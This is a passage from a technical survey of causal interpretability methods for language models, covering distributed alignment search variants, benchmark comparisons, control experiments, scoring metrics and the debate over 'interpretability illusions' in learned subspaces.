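The researchers sampled about 100 runs and separated those in which the learned width shrank to zero from the successful ones, in which it didn't. In the successful runs, each variable took up 5 to 10% of the residual stream, or roughly 200 to 400 dimensions. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) rose early in training and stayed stable while the subspace narrowed.

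### Transfer tests and an untrained network

If the model really uses a boundary check, that check should also work in prompts not used for training. To test this, the researchers kept the learned rotations fixed and changed the prompts.

| Test | Alpaca's accuracy | Peak IIA | Correlation with the original map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts, both boundaries | 0.85 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| New price bracket, left boundary | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
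| Irrelevant sentence in front | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no" | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

For the new bracket, the researchers trained on bounds of 5.49 and 8.49 and tested on bounds of 2.51 and 5.51. A price of 4.00 is above the new lower bound but below the old one. If the subspace had stored "above 5.49" instead of the result of the comparison, swaps using prices like this would have failed.

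Adding sentences such as "Fireflies choreograph nightly light shows" changed the context and the position of every later token. With the new answer words, IIA fell mainly at the last token in the top layers. Excluding the top three layers at that token raised the correlation from 0.87 to 0.92. The subspaces at that token in the top layers probably encoded the word "yes" or "no" itself, while those in earlier layers encoded the result of a check.

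The score also depended on the orientation of the subspace. At layer 10, replacing the learned rotation with a random one of the same width lowered IIA for both boundaries from 0.83 to 0.53.

The most instructive control was a LLaMA network with random weights, which could not do the task. Boundless DAS reached an IIA of up to 69% in its first layer, depending on the token. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 66%, and the learned subspaces pushed the output towards one answer without distinguishing the two cases. The researchers could make the same network output "dog" or "give" in the same way. All of these scores fell to 0% on the transfer tests and when the researchers applied the rotation to a second untrained network. By this standard, the peaks of 0.70 and 0.72 for the midpoint and bracket models are weak evidence, even before considering which locations the sweep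 covered.

The study also ran swaps on questions that Alpaca got wrong. IIA for both boundaries was 0.71, compared with 0.88 on questions it got right, and the map of scores still resembled the original (a correlation of 0.84). Alpaca may therefore perform the same checks on these questions and narrowly miss the right answer. If so, filtering out errors limits the findings less than it seems to, though this doesn't explain why the errors happen.

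### Letting another network choose the tokens

With Boundless DAS, the experimenter still has to choose the token position. In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to choose it. This network is an eight-block transformer that takes a description such as "the country of a city" and attends to the target model's states on the base and source prompts. It produces a vector that represents the concept and uses it in two ways.

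First, it scores every pairing of a base token with a source token, along with the option of leaving a base token unchanged. For the prompts "Vienna is in" and "I love Paris", it should pair the last token of "Vienna" with "Paris". Second, it computes a vector v from the concept and uses it to reflect a learned set of perpendicular directions:

H = I − 2vvᵀ/(vᵀv)

Each concept gets its own subspace, and the directions stay perpendicular because a reflection preserves lengths and angles. As in Boundless DAS, training uses a weighted mixture of states, and testing uses a hard choice that pairs each base token with at most one source token. The experimenter still sets the layer and the number of dimensions, k. Sun and colleagues used 128 dimensions in Llama 3 8B and found the best results around layer 15.

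On *RAVEL*, HyperDAS scored 84.7, compared with 76.0 for MDAS, which was always applied at the last token of the entity's name. The score is the average of how often a swap changes the intended attribute and how often it leaves the other attributes unchanged. A single HyperDAS network trained on all five entity types scored 80.7.

The method is also more prone to shortcuts. If the second network's input shows that the base prompt asks for a country while the description names a latitude, the network can score well by making no swap. Sun and colleagues therefore hid the part of the prompt that names the attribute. Without a penalty on pairing one source token with many base tokens, the network copied the last token of the entity's name into most of the base prompt. With too large a penalty, it blended all the states. Both versions scored about 94% when they could mix states, but failed when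 the test required one-to-one pairs.

Some of the chosen locations are hard to interpret. For entity names with three tokens, the best version usually read the attribute from the last token of the source name but wrote it to the second-to-last token of the base name. If a concept has one location, reading and writing should use the same place. A version that treats the two prompts alike averaged only 76.9, hardly better than MDAS. It did much better than MDAS on cities (83.9 against 66.9) but much worse on verbs (62.6 against 77.0).

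One epoch of training HyperDAS took about 2.4 times as much computation as one epoch of training MDAS. HyperDAS also needs 52 GB of memory on top of the target model, while MDAS needs 4.1 GB per attribute. HyperDAS therefore saves memory only when someone trains at least 13 attributes at once. Training the attributes one after another keeps the memory MDAS needs at 4.1 GB.

### Three ways to choose a pronoun

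*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) shows what Boundless DAS can add when several mechanisms may be active together. In its texts, a technician goes by "they", a customer goes by "she", and the last sentence needs a pronoun for the technician. A model that has linked the technician to "they" gives the right answer, while one that repeats the most recent pronoun says "she" and one that follows a stereotype says "he".

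The researchers trained subspaces for all three mechanisms at every second layer of six models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and kept the best layer for each. Peak IIA ranged from 0.60 to 1.00, so every mechanism seemed to be present in every model. But the search used mixed pairs, and a swap can score well when two mechanisms predict the same pronoun. The researchers then trained again on pairs designed to isolate each mechanism. In Gemma 2 9B, IIA for the correct link fell from 1.00 in the search to 0.52 on the pairs that isolate it.

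They also froze each rotation and tested it on the pairs designed for the other mechanisms. The recency subspace usually did well where the other two did badly, and vice versa. The subspaces for the correct link and the stereotype behaved alike, so the evidence is stronger for two separate mechanisms than for three.

The study's main result is that a mixture of the three explains 91 to 99.5% of model behaviour. This percentage measures how closely a fitted formula matches the probabilities of the three pronouns after whole-state patching, with no learned subspace, and is not an IIA. The measure is also lenient. In Llama 3.1 8B, the full mixture scored 0.970, and a formula with only the correct link scored 0.949, even though the model chose the right pronoun only about half the time when the text mentioned a second person.

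### Planning a search

Whole-state patching is a quick first step because it needs no training. Researchers should record whether the output changes at all, because a useful site can have a low IIA if the whole state carries several variables. Trinley and colleagues considered a full DAS search infeasible for models with 32 to 72 billion parameters, so they chose layers by patching whole states on 200 examples and taking the last layer at which the output still favored the base pronoun.

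Short training runs can then narrow the choice. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* compares layers with k = 4 and only 200 training steps, and tries other values of k at a single layer. It compares each learned subspace with five random ones of the same size, and also tests swapping everything outside the learned subspace. If swapping the rest also changes the answer, the subspace isn't the only part of the state that carries the variable.

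Large differences between seeds at the same site are one sign that gradient descent has stopped at a poor rotation. Another is a training score that falls as k grows, because in a wide layer a larger subspace can usually match a smaller one by adding a direction that has no effect. If only the held-out score falls, overfitting is more likely. The price study, like the original DAS experiments, reported the best of three seeds. A comparison of causal models also needs the spread between seeds and an interval for each score. Sasaki and colleagues repeated their training with three seeds and resampled the test set 10,000 times.

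Choosing the highest-scoring of many sites inflates its score, even when each score comes from held-out pairs. If 100 independent sites all had a true IIA of 50%, the best would typically score about 59% on 200 test pairs and 54% on 1,000. The chosen site, k and seed therefore need a final test on pairs not used in the search, preferably with new templates or answer words.

In the price study, each run took about an hour and a half on one A100 graphics card, and all the experiments together took roughly two weeks on 16 cards. The pronoun study used about 150 card-hours in total. If computing time is limited, it's better to skip some layers in the first sweep than to drop the repeated seeds or the final test, because neighbouring layers usually give similar scores and a later run can test the skipped ones.

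## Scoring a direction with controls and benchmarks

Testing on fresh pairs removes the bias from picking the best of many runs, but one good score doesn't establish what a direction represents. If a direction represents a city's country, swapping along it should change the country the model names without changing its answers about the city's language or continent. This should hold for cities and sentences that weren't used in the search. The test also needs controls to check that the score is well above what the same procedure achieves when the direction doesn't represent the country.

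### What each control rules out

| Control | What the experimenter does | What a high score on the control would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | Swap along k random perpendicular directions | Any disturbance of this size has the effect |
| Untrained network | Repeat the search on random weights | The search needs nothing that the network learned |
| Arbitrary labels | Repeat the search with unrelated target words | The search can push the output towards any words |
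| Neuron-aligned baseline | Swap the best k neurons | The variable doesn't need a rotation |
| Whole-state patching | Swap the entire state at the site | The pairs don't test whether the swap is selective |
| Wrong site | Repeat the search where the variable should be absent | Success doesn't depend on the claimed location |
| Rival causal model | Repeat the search with another model's predictions | The test can't separate the two hypotheses |

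Some of these controls are easy to beat. A random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional stream contains, on average, k/d of the squared distance between two states. In a 4,096-dimensional stream, a swap along one random direction therefore barely moves the state, while a random 2,048-dimensional subspace accounts for half of the squared distance. In a model that reads from left to right, a token before the first difference between two prompts has the same state in both runs, so a swap there can't change anything. A later token with no role in the hypothesis is a better choice for the wrong-site control.

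The score of a swap that does nothing is another useful baseline, and it requires no computation. Several published scores are close to or below it.

### Answers changed and logits shifted

IIA counts the answers that match the causal model's prediction and ignores how close the others came. Measures based on logits record the size of the change instead. For a base input with answer y_b and a source input with answer y_s, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, define the effect of a swap as the log odds-ratio

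log [ p(y_b)/p(y_s) · p′(y_s)/p′(y_b) ]

where p and p′ are the model's probabilities on the base input before and after the swap. This equals the fall in the logit difference between y_b and y_s. An effect of 0 means no change, and an effect of 4 multiplies the odds of the source answer against the base answer by about 55.

The two kinds of measure can rank directions in opposite orders. In this invented example, a positive logit difference means that the model gives the base answer the higher logit, and every swap should make the difference negative.

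| Pair | Logit difference before | After swapping along A | After swapping along B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 9 | 7 | −5.5 |
| Answers changed | | 75% | 25% |
| Average effect | | 2 | 4 |

Direction B has twice the average effect of A but changes a third as many answers, because one large shift dominates its average. IIA ignores the size of shifts that don't change the answer, so a swap that lowered the logit difference from 9 to 1 would count as a complete failure. The log odds-ratio also compares only two words. If a swap makes "was" the most likely word when the expected word is "are", it counts as an error under IIA, but the log odds-ratio may still be high.

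The log odds-ratio also has no upper limit, so a swap that overshoots gets a better score. For sentences about who gave what to whom, *MIB* instead uses a causal model to predict the logit difference and scores the squared error, which penalises an effect that is too large as much as one that is too small. On this measure, where lower is better, DAS scored 2.08 for the identity of the sentence's subject, compared with 2.82 for swapping whole attention-head outputs. A logit measure and IIA can both be reported from the same runs.

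### Ranking methods on grammar

CausalGym uses the log odds-ratio to compare methods on 29 grammatical tasks, 28 of them adapted from SyntaxGym, an earlier collection of tests for language models. In one task, the base "The author near the senators" should be followed by "is", and the source "The authors near the senators" by "are". The comparison covers Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each method finds one direction per layer and sentence position from 400 training examples and is tested on 100 others. A method's score is its log odds-ratio at the best position in each layer, averaged over layers.

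To measure how much effect a method can create by itself, the researchers replaced the two answers with "dog" and "give" and repeated the experiment. Selectivity is the effect on the real task minus the effect on this control task. The scores below are for the largest model.

| Method | Effect | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Mean difference | 2.91 | 2.85 |
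| K-means | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| PCA | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| LDA | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS has by far the largest effect, but the probe is more selective. This reversal appears in every model with at least 160 million parameters. (Selectivity can exceed the effect because a swap may slightly lower the odds of the control answer.)

The control isn't an equal test of the methods, though. A probe is trained without the output words, so it finds the same direction whether the answers are "is" and "are" or "dog" and "give". DAS trains on the output and learns a new direction when the words change. Its low selectivity shows that a large effect is weak evidence on its own, since DAS can produce one without any link to grammar. This doesn't show that the direction DAS learned for "is" and "are" is wrong.

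LDA did barely better than a random direction, even though it uses the labels. One likely reason is that LDA gives little weight to axes along which states vary a lot, so two states differ little along its direction and the swap hardly changes the base state.

DAS also found effects in an untrained 1-billion-parameter model. But in the trained version, DAS and the probe largely agreed on which sentence positions mattered at each layer. This agreement is useful evidence about location, because the probe can't create an effect by optimising the output. A re-analysis of CausalGym's scores later examined whether learned swaps have larger effects than the network's own states do.

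### Leaving other facts alone

All of CausalGym's pairs call for a change of answer, so a direction that carries several things at once can still score well. *RAVEL* tests for this with cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Its 3,552 cities each have a country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude. For a direction that should carry attribute A, the benchmark computes

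Cause = share of swaps after which the answer about A is the source's
Iso = share of swaps after which answers about other attributes are still the base's
Score = (Cause + Iso)/2

If the direction encodes only the continent, replacing Paris's component along it with Tokyo's should change the model's answer for Paris's continent from "Europe" to "Asia", but the model should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". To test generalisation, one split holds out half of the entities and another holds out half of the prompt templates. The original study used Llama 2 7B, made the swap at the last token of the entity's name, and reported results for each method's best layer.

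| Method | Unseen entities | Unseen templates |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-task DAS (MDAS) | 60.1 | 65.6 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task neuron mask | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Neuron mask | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Adversarial linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Whole state | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 |

A neuron mask gives each neuron a weight that determines whether the swap replaces it, and gradient descent adjusts the weights so that the swap produces the predicted answers. This provides a neuron-aligned baseline much faster than an exhaustive search does.

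A swap that did nothing would score about 50, with an Iso of 100% and a Cause near 0%. Whole-state patching, PCA and the sparse autoencoder all score below that. The autoencoder is at a disadvantage because it rebuilds the state imperfectly, which can change an answer even before the swap. Only scores above about 50 improve on doing nothing, so the gap between 56.5 and 60.1 is more substantial than it looks.

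MDAS does better because its loss has a second term, an average cross-entropy that penalizes changes to the other attributes. Without this term, DAS learned a direction for the continent that also changed the time zone in 62% of swaps. Using more dimensions generally raised the Cause score and lowered the Iso score. MDAS reached high scores with only 4% of the dimensions.

Even MDAS couldn't separate country from language, or latitude from longitude, although it could separate language from continent. All five supervised methods struggled with the same pairs, which suggests that the cause is in Llama itself. If Llama works out a city's language partly from its country, changing the country should change the language. A low Iso score would then be accurate, and a causal model that treats the attributes as independent would be wrong.

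### Comparing methods across tasks

*MIB* includes part of RAVEL and adds variables from multiple-choice questions, addition and other tasks. Participants submit a reversible map of the state, such as a rotation, and specify which of the resulting coordinates should hold the variable. The organisers run the swaps on test examples that participants never see. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, November 2025) reported new entries from one team, which added nonlinear steps to DAS. These are the IIA scores for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

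| Method | Position of the right option | Country of a city | Carry digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (91) | 58 (64) | 54 (65) |
| Neuron mask | 66 (73) | 53 (59) | 47 (58) |
| Mask over principal components | 53 (74) | 48 (54) | 37 (56) |
| Mask over SAE entries | 58 (65) | 50 (57) | 38 (55) |
| Whole state | 46 (68) | 47 (53) | 35 (45) |
| DAS with tanh | no entry | 70 (79) | 53 (65) |
| DAS with an MLP and tanh | 81 (94) | 70 (78) | no entry |

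DAS generally performed best among the original methods. It was also the only one that learned its directions from the causal model's predictions, while the masks could only select from existing directions. Masks over SAE entries did no better than masks over neurons, so someone who already has a causal variable in mind has a reason to try neurons before training a dictionary.

A swap that does nothing gets a different score in each column. For the country, it scores about 50% because half of the prompts ask about another attribute, and whole-state patching does no better on average. For the carry digit, replacing the carry of 17 + 25 with that of 30 + 47 should change the answer from 42 to 32. Half of the source sums are random, and the other half always have a different carry from the base. Two random sums have the same carry about half the time, so a swap that does nothing is right for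 about 25% of all pairs.

Llama's results are clearly above that floor, but no method came close to isolating the carry. In Gemma 2 2B, which splits numbers into single digits, DAS reached only 35% at its best layer, the same as whole-state patching. These models may add without a carry variable, or they may store one in a form that a linear swap can't isolate.

The nonlinear steps raised the country score by 12 points on average but didn't help with the carry. The gain on multiple-choice questions is small, and that test set has only 50 questions. Arad and colleagues warn that nonlinear maps are flexible enough to find features the model doesn't have, and call for more controls. They also state that the nonlinear steps were active only during training. If so, the final swap was still linear, and the improvement may come from a better search for the subspace. A run with arbitrary labels or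 random weights would help settle this.

### Trained in one language, tested in another

Held-out entities and templates still resemble the training data. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* instead learns a direction in one language and applies it, unchanged, in others. For example, a direction trained on the English pair "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet" should also switch the predicted Italian verb from "è" ("is") to "sono" ("are"). The study covers 15 languages, three constructions and four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters.

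Transfer between languages was significantly stronger than on two controls. One kept the sentences but paired them with unrelated words such as "dog" and "run", and the other applied the direction to a different construction. The first control keeps the direction fixed to test whether it is specific to the grammatical choice, whereas CausalGym used DAS to learn a new direction for the arbitrary words, which tests what the search can produce.

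The sentences were close translations of one another, so a direction might have matched words instead of grammar. The researchers therefore tested two of the constructions with different words that follow the same rule, and transfer broadly remained above the controls. Transfer also weakened as the grammatical distance between two languages grew, at every sentence position they analysed. These results are all log odds-ratios, which show that the direction shifts the other languages' predictions but not how often it changes the answer.

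### Testing the scores themselves

Nobody knows the true causal model of a language model, so a benchmark on one can't show whether false explanations ever score highly. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) built ten systems with known explanations, including a gas, logic circuits, a 1970s processor and a small transformer compiled from a sorting program. They deliberately broke each explanation and tested whether more than 30 metrics could distinguish the valid version from the broken one. Measures of how well an explanation reproduces outputs or internal similarities were unreliable, and the causal measures did best.

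IIA was not among the winners. In six further experiments, each with a subtle planted error, it detected only two. Méloux and colleagues propose the causal abstraction error, which detected all six:

CAE = average of D(H after an intervention, τ(N after the matching intervention))

D measures the distance between the two results, and τ translates the network's values into those of the causal model, as before. Unlike IIA, CAE can compare intermediate variables as well as the output, and it can set values that no input produces. It also adds noise to parts of the system that the explanation leaves out. If this changes the output, those parts are relevant. Without the noise, CAE missed two of the six errors.

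Adding noise makes sense only for parts that are irrelevant under the hypothesis. In the invented layer that stores a + b along one direction and c along the other, adding noise to the second direction should change the answer. Noise can also push a network into states it wouldn't otherwise reach, and in one of the six experiments it made the broken explanation harder to detect. The researchers built the translation τ by hand for every system, so the study doesn't show how either score behaves when gradient descent is used to find the best subspace.

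For most of the systems, about 30 interventions were enough to detect a broken explanation. The number needed depends on how often the explanation fails. If it is wrong for a share p of the possible tests, n random tests include at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Thirty tests have a 96% chance of catching an error that affects 10% of cases, but an error that affects 1% of cases takes about 300 tests for a similar chance. Targeted pairs can reduce that number if the experimenter knows which rare case to look for.

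### Repairing a partly correct hypothesis

A middling IIA can hide a group of inputs for which the hypothesis holds almost perfectly. *Bucketing the Good Apples* gives a procedure for finding such groups:

1. Keep the inputs that the model answers correctly.
2. Find a candidate site and subspace, for example with DAS.
3. Swap between pairs of inputs in both directions, link two inputs if both swaps succeed, and look for large groups ("buckets") in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked.
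4. Train a classifier to predict an input's bucket, and check the prediction on new inputs.

The paper's first example is a version of GPT-2 small fine-tuned to compute y = (p AND q) OR r, where p, q and r are each true half the time. When the researchers searched for y, they found an early site with an IIA of 0.78. The bucket there consisted mainly of inputs where "p AND q" is false, and for those inputs y equals r, so the site seems to represent only r. Swapping only r would give the wrong answer when the source's r is false and "p AND q" differs between the two runs, which happens in 0.5 × 0.375 = 19% of pairs. The expected IIA would then be about 0.81, close to the observed 0.78.

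The researchers then added "p AND q" to the causal model as a variable, found it at another site, and repeated the procedure to separate p from q. This recovered the whole formula and showed that the network doesn't use the equivalent formula (p OR r) AND (q OR r).

In another experiment, Gemma 2 2B had to recall one of ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer". The hypothesis was that the model looks up a statement by its position in the list. Only 24% of the pairs were linked, but the bucket contained mostly the first three statements and the last one. Using those four positions as the rule gave an IIA of 90% on new inputs, and a classifier based on SAE features gave 98%. The position hypothesis thus holds near the ends of the list, but explaining recall from the middle requires a different mechanism.

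A high score within a bucket is also uninformative if none of the bucket's pairs should change the answer, because a swap that does nothing would pass. MDAS, applied to the language of cities in Llama 3.1 8B, reached an IIA of only 14.3% on held-out data, but about 98% in the buckets for English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities. If the base and source cities have the same language, the swap should leave the answer unchanged. The same applies to the logic task when "p AND q" is true in both runs, because y is then always true.

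When Pîslar and colleagues combine causal models, they assign inputs that fit none of them to a model that gives the right answer without any intermediate variables. This model can't fail a swap test because it has no intermediate variables to swap. Assigning every input to it would therefore always give an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, but would explain nothing about how the network computes its answers.

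In the logic task, one could claim that the early site carries y for all inputs, with an IIA of 78%, or only for the 75% of inputs where "p AND q" is false, with a much higher IIA. The second claim is more useful if "p AND q" is known before the swaps, because one can then tell which inputs the claim covers.

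## Swaps that work through an inactive pathway

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures whether a swap gives the predicted output, but not how the network produced it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a learned swap can produce the predicted output through a mechanism that the network never uses on ordinary inputs. They called this an interpretability illusion, because the experimenter believes the search found a variable that the swap itself created. Several developers of distributed alignment search (DAS) replied that such cases are not illusions. The two groups disagree partly about the evidence and partly about what it means for a subspace to represent something.

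### Combining two directions that do nothing alone

A swap along a direction u changes the output only if the base and source states differ along u and later layers respond to changes along u. A direction that carries the concept in ordinary runs meets both conditions. But so can the sum of two unrelated directions, one that differs between the two states but has no effect on later layers, and one that affects later layers but is the same in both states.

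Let W be the weight matrix through which the rest of the network reads the activation, and let n and r be perpendicular unit vectors. States vary along n with the concept, but Wn = 0, so changes along n have no effect. Changes along r would alter the output in the desired way, but every input gives the same value there. A swap along either one does nothing. For their sum, u = (n + r)/√2, the swap formula gives

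u·hₛ − u·hₓ = (n·hₛ − n·hₓ)/√2
h′ = hₓ + ½(n·hₛ − n·hₓ)(n + r)
Wh′ = Whₓ + ½(n·hₛ − n·hₓ)Wr

The difference between the inputs comes entirely from n, but the swap changes the output only through r. The shift along r is proportional to cos α sin α, where α is the angle between u and n. This product is largest at 45 degrees, so equal weights on n and r give the strongest effect.

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network of three neurons that copies its input. The first weights are (1, 0, 1), so an input x produces the state (x, 0, x). The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so neuron 1 has no effect on the output. Neuron 2 would affect the output but is always 0, so the output comes entirely from neuron 3. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, a successful swap should give 5.

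| What the swap replaces | State after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neurons 1 and 2 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Value along (0.71, 0.71, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last swap leaves neuron 3 at its base value and sets neuron 2 to 2, a value that no input produces. The network then gives the source's answer for every pair of inputs, so the swap's IIA is 100% and testing on held-out pairs can't reveal the problem.

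### A learned direction in an MLP layer

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real model, GPT-2 small, using prompts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". The correct next word is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues had earlier found that four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second, and that "name mover" heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little.

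The source prompt reverses the order of the two names in the first sentence. If a swap transfers only the position signal, the name movers should attend to the wrong name, and the model should answer "John". The researchers used DAS to learn one direction in the activation space of the layer 8 MLP's 3,072 neurons and another in the residual stream after that layer, both at the last token. They tested the directions on names, objects, places and a sentence template that they had not used in training.

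Their main score is the percentage by which a swap reduces the logit difference between the correct and incorrect names. At 100%, the two names have equal logits on average, and above 100% the incorrect name tends to have the higher logit. A negative score means the swap increased the difference in favor of the correct name.

| Swap | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
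| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its read part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its unread part only | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its read part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its unread part only | 13.9% | 0.4% |

The MLP's second matrix converts 3,072 neuron values into 768 residual-stream values, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations don't affect its output. The learned direction is the sum of its projection onto the dimensions that the matrix uses and a remainder. The remainder has no effect by itself, but without it the direction keeps only 29% of its effect (13.5 out of 46.7). Swapping the whole layer doesn't push the model towards the wrong name. Both results are consistent with the three-neuron network.

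In ordinary runs, the layer's output carried little information about name order along the direction that the name movers respond to. After the swap, it carried a strong signal for the opposite order. Using more dimensions did not remove the problem. Swapping a 100-dimensional MLP subspace removed 62% of the logit difference, but only 17% after the researchers separated the read and unread parts.

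One control used an MLP with random weights. The researchers learned a direction in its activations, swapped activations along that direction, and added the resulting change in its output to the real MLP's output. This had an even larger effect than swapping along the original direction. The effect therefore did not require anything the trained MLP had learned. A layer could produce it as long as the layer received the position signal and could write to the residual stream before the name movers read from it.

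### Evidence for the residual-stream direction

The residual-stream direction passed the same test. No single matrix reads the stream, so Makelov and colleagues used the query matrices of three name movers, which determine where those heads attend. These matrices read 192 of the stream's 768 dimensions. Removing the rest lowered the effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%. (Both exceed the effect of swapping the whole stream, an excess that Tanyel and Ayvaz later studied in general.)

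The researchers also used gradients of attention scores, instead of the model's answers, to compute the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other. This gradient direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the DAS direction, far more than chance would produce. The read part of the gradient direction was 98% as long as the whole direction, compared with 91% for the DAS direction and about 50% for a random one. Both the gradient and DAS directions clearly separated the two name orders in ordinary runs.

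Finally, the researchers measured what each attention head and MLP layer writes along the DAS direction. Only the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as the source of the position signal wrote different values for the two name orders. This connects the direction to components known to write and read the position signal, which a high IIA does not establish.

### Changing a fact where the model doesn't store it

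Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. For each pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, they learned a direction in the MLP activations. Swapping the activations along that direction made the model answer, for example, that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output, and swapping the whole MLP activation did little.

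These swaps are closely related to ROME, a 2022 method that edits a fact by changing an MLP layer's second matrix from W to W + abᵀ. For any swap along u at one token, one can choose

a = (u·hₛ − u·hₓ)Wu, with b·hₓ = 1

and the edited matrix produces exactly the same output at that token as the swap. The edit also acts at every other token, but in practice this made little difference to the answers. The researchers could also approximate ROME's own edits with a change along one MLP direction in layers 20 to 35. Without its unread part, that change hardly raised the probability of the new answer.

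This could explain why Hase and colleagues found that ROME can change a fact even in layers that don't seem to store it. An edit is allowed to alter the model, so using an inactive pathway is fine if the aim is to change the answer. But a successful edit doesn't show that the layer stored the fact.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) first applied the removal test to neuron 3 of the toy network, which Makelov and colleagues regard as faithful. The part of the neuron's direction (0, 0, 1) that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). For inputs 1 and 5, the states differ by (4, 0, 4), so a swap along this part raises the output by only 0.8, from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5. Neuron 3 keeps 20% of its effect, so the test would classify it as an illusion.

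The 20% figure depends on using a vector of length 0.45 in a formula that requires unit vectors. With the vector rescaled to length 1, the swap gives 5, the full effect, so there is no loss. A footnote in the reply is therefore wrong that this rescaling, which Makelov and colleagues do in their code, would make the loss larger.

However, rescaling doesn't make the test informative here. The misleading direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) keeps 40% of its effect without rescaling and 100% with it. This network has only one set of output weights, so the read part of either direction points along (0, 2, 1), and the rescaled swaps are identical. The test can distinguish the two directions only if neurons 1 and 2 form one component, like an MLP layer, and neuron 3 is a path around it, like the residual stream. Within that component, the read part of the misleading direction is neuron 2, and swapping it has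 no effect.

Wu and colleagues also argue that variation in unread directions is normal, because the inputs determine which states occur, and those states can vary in dimensions that the next matrix ignores. This is correct, and a large unread part is not suspicious by itself. In GPT-2's MLP, the unread part of a random direction has 87% of the direction's length. But this doesn't explain the drop from 46.7% to 13.5%. If the base and source states differ exactly along u, the rescaled read part has the same effect as u, however long the unread part is. The MLP direction's unread and read parts have lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, so the states in such a pair would differ 0.87 times as much along the unread part as along the read part. If the logits respond roughly linearly, the observed drop implies that the states actually differ about six times as much along the unread part.

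The reply's third objection is that the effect is small. The MLP direction flips only 4.2% of answers, while GPT-2 gets about 92% of the prompts right, so Wu and colleagues read the result as a failure to find any relevant structure. They reproduced the contrast in their own training runs, where IIA was 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. An experimenter who relied on IIA would not have claimed that this MLP direction represents name position. They add that the share of the logit difference removed can be misleading. For example, lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the difference without changing any answer.

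GPT-2 starts from a much stronger preference, though. The average logit difference is about 3.3, or odds of 27 to 1 for the right name, and removing 46.7% of it still leaves odds of about 6 to 1. The position signal also comes from several heads, so one component may matter without flipping answers by itself. In the reply, for example, DAS scored 0% on every individual head in layer 8, even though leaving out head 6 or head 10 lowered the combined heads' score the most. A flip rate near zero is therefore weak evidence that a component is irrelevant.

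The criticism of the fact experiment is stronger because that experiment has a weakness the name experiment doesn't. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts, so the direction could overfit. The causal model was also uninformative, since it specified only that the swap should return the source's answer. These experiments do show that an MLP swap can force a particular answer, but a normal DAS study would have tested the direction on other facts.

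### Two meanings of "represents"

Wu and colleagues agree that swaps of this kind will be common in MLP layers, but they call them "a simple fact about the geometry of representations". By the standard of causal abstraction, successful swaps are enough for a subspace to represent a variable, and more than one subspace can pass. They point out that rotating the first two neurons of the toy network turns its computation into

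output = x − x + x

Swapping the first term from 1 to 5 gives 5 − 1 + 1 = 5, the same total as swapping the last term. On this view, the MLP contains two signals that normally cancel, and the swap changes only one of them.

Makelov and colleagues want a stronger condition, that in ordinary runs the subspace carries the variable through the components the model uses for the task. They accept that they can't rule out the cancelling signals mathematically and that their own toy network has no uniquely correct axes. They give two reasons against cancellation in GPT-2, the random-weight control and a general argument. If one component writes a concept to the residual stream and a later one reads it, any MLP between them also receives the concept, and the MLP's second matrix can write in almost any direction. A misleading subspace should therefore exist in nearly every such layer, and it would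 be surprising if all of them contained real signals that cancel almost perfectly.

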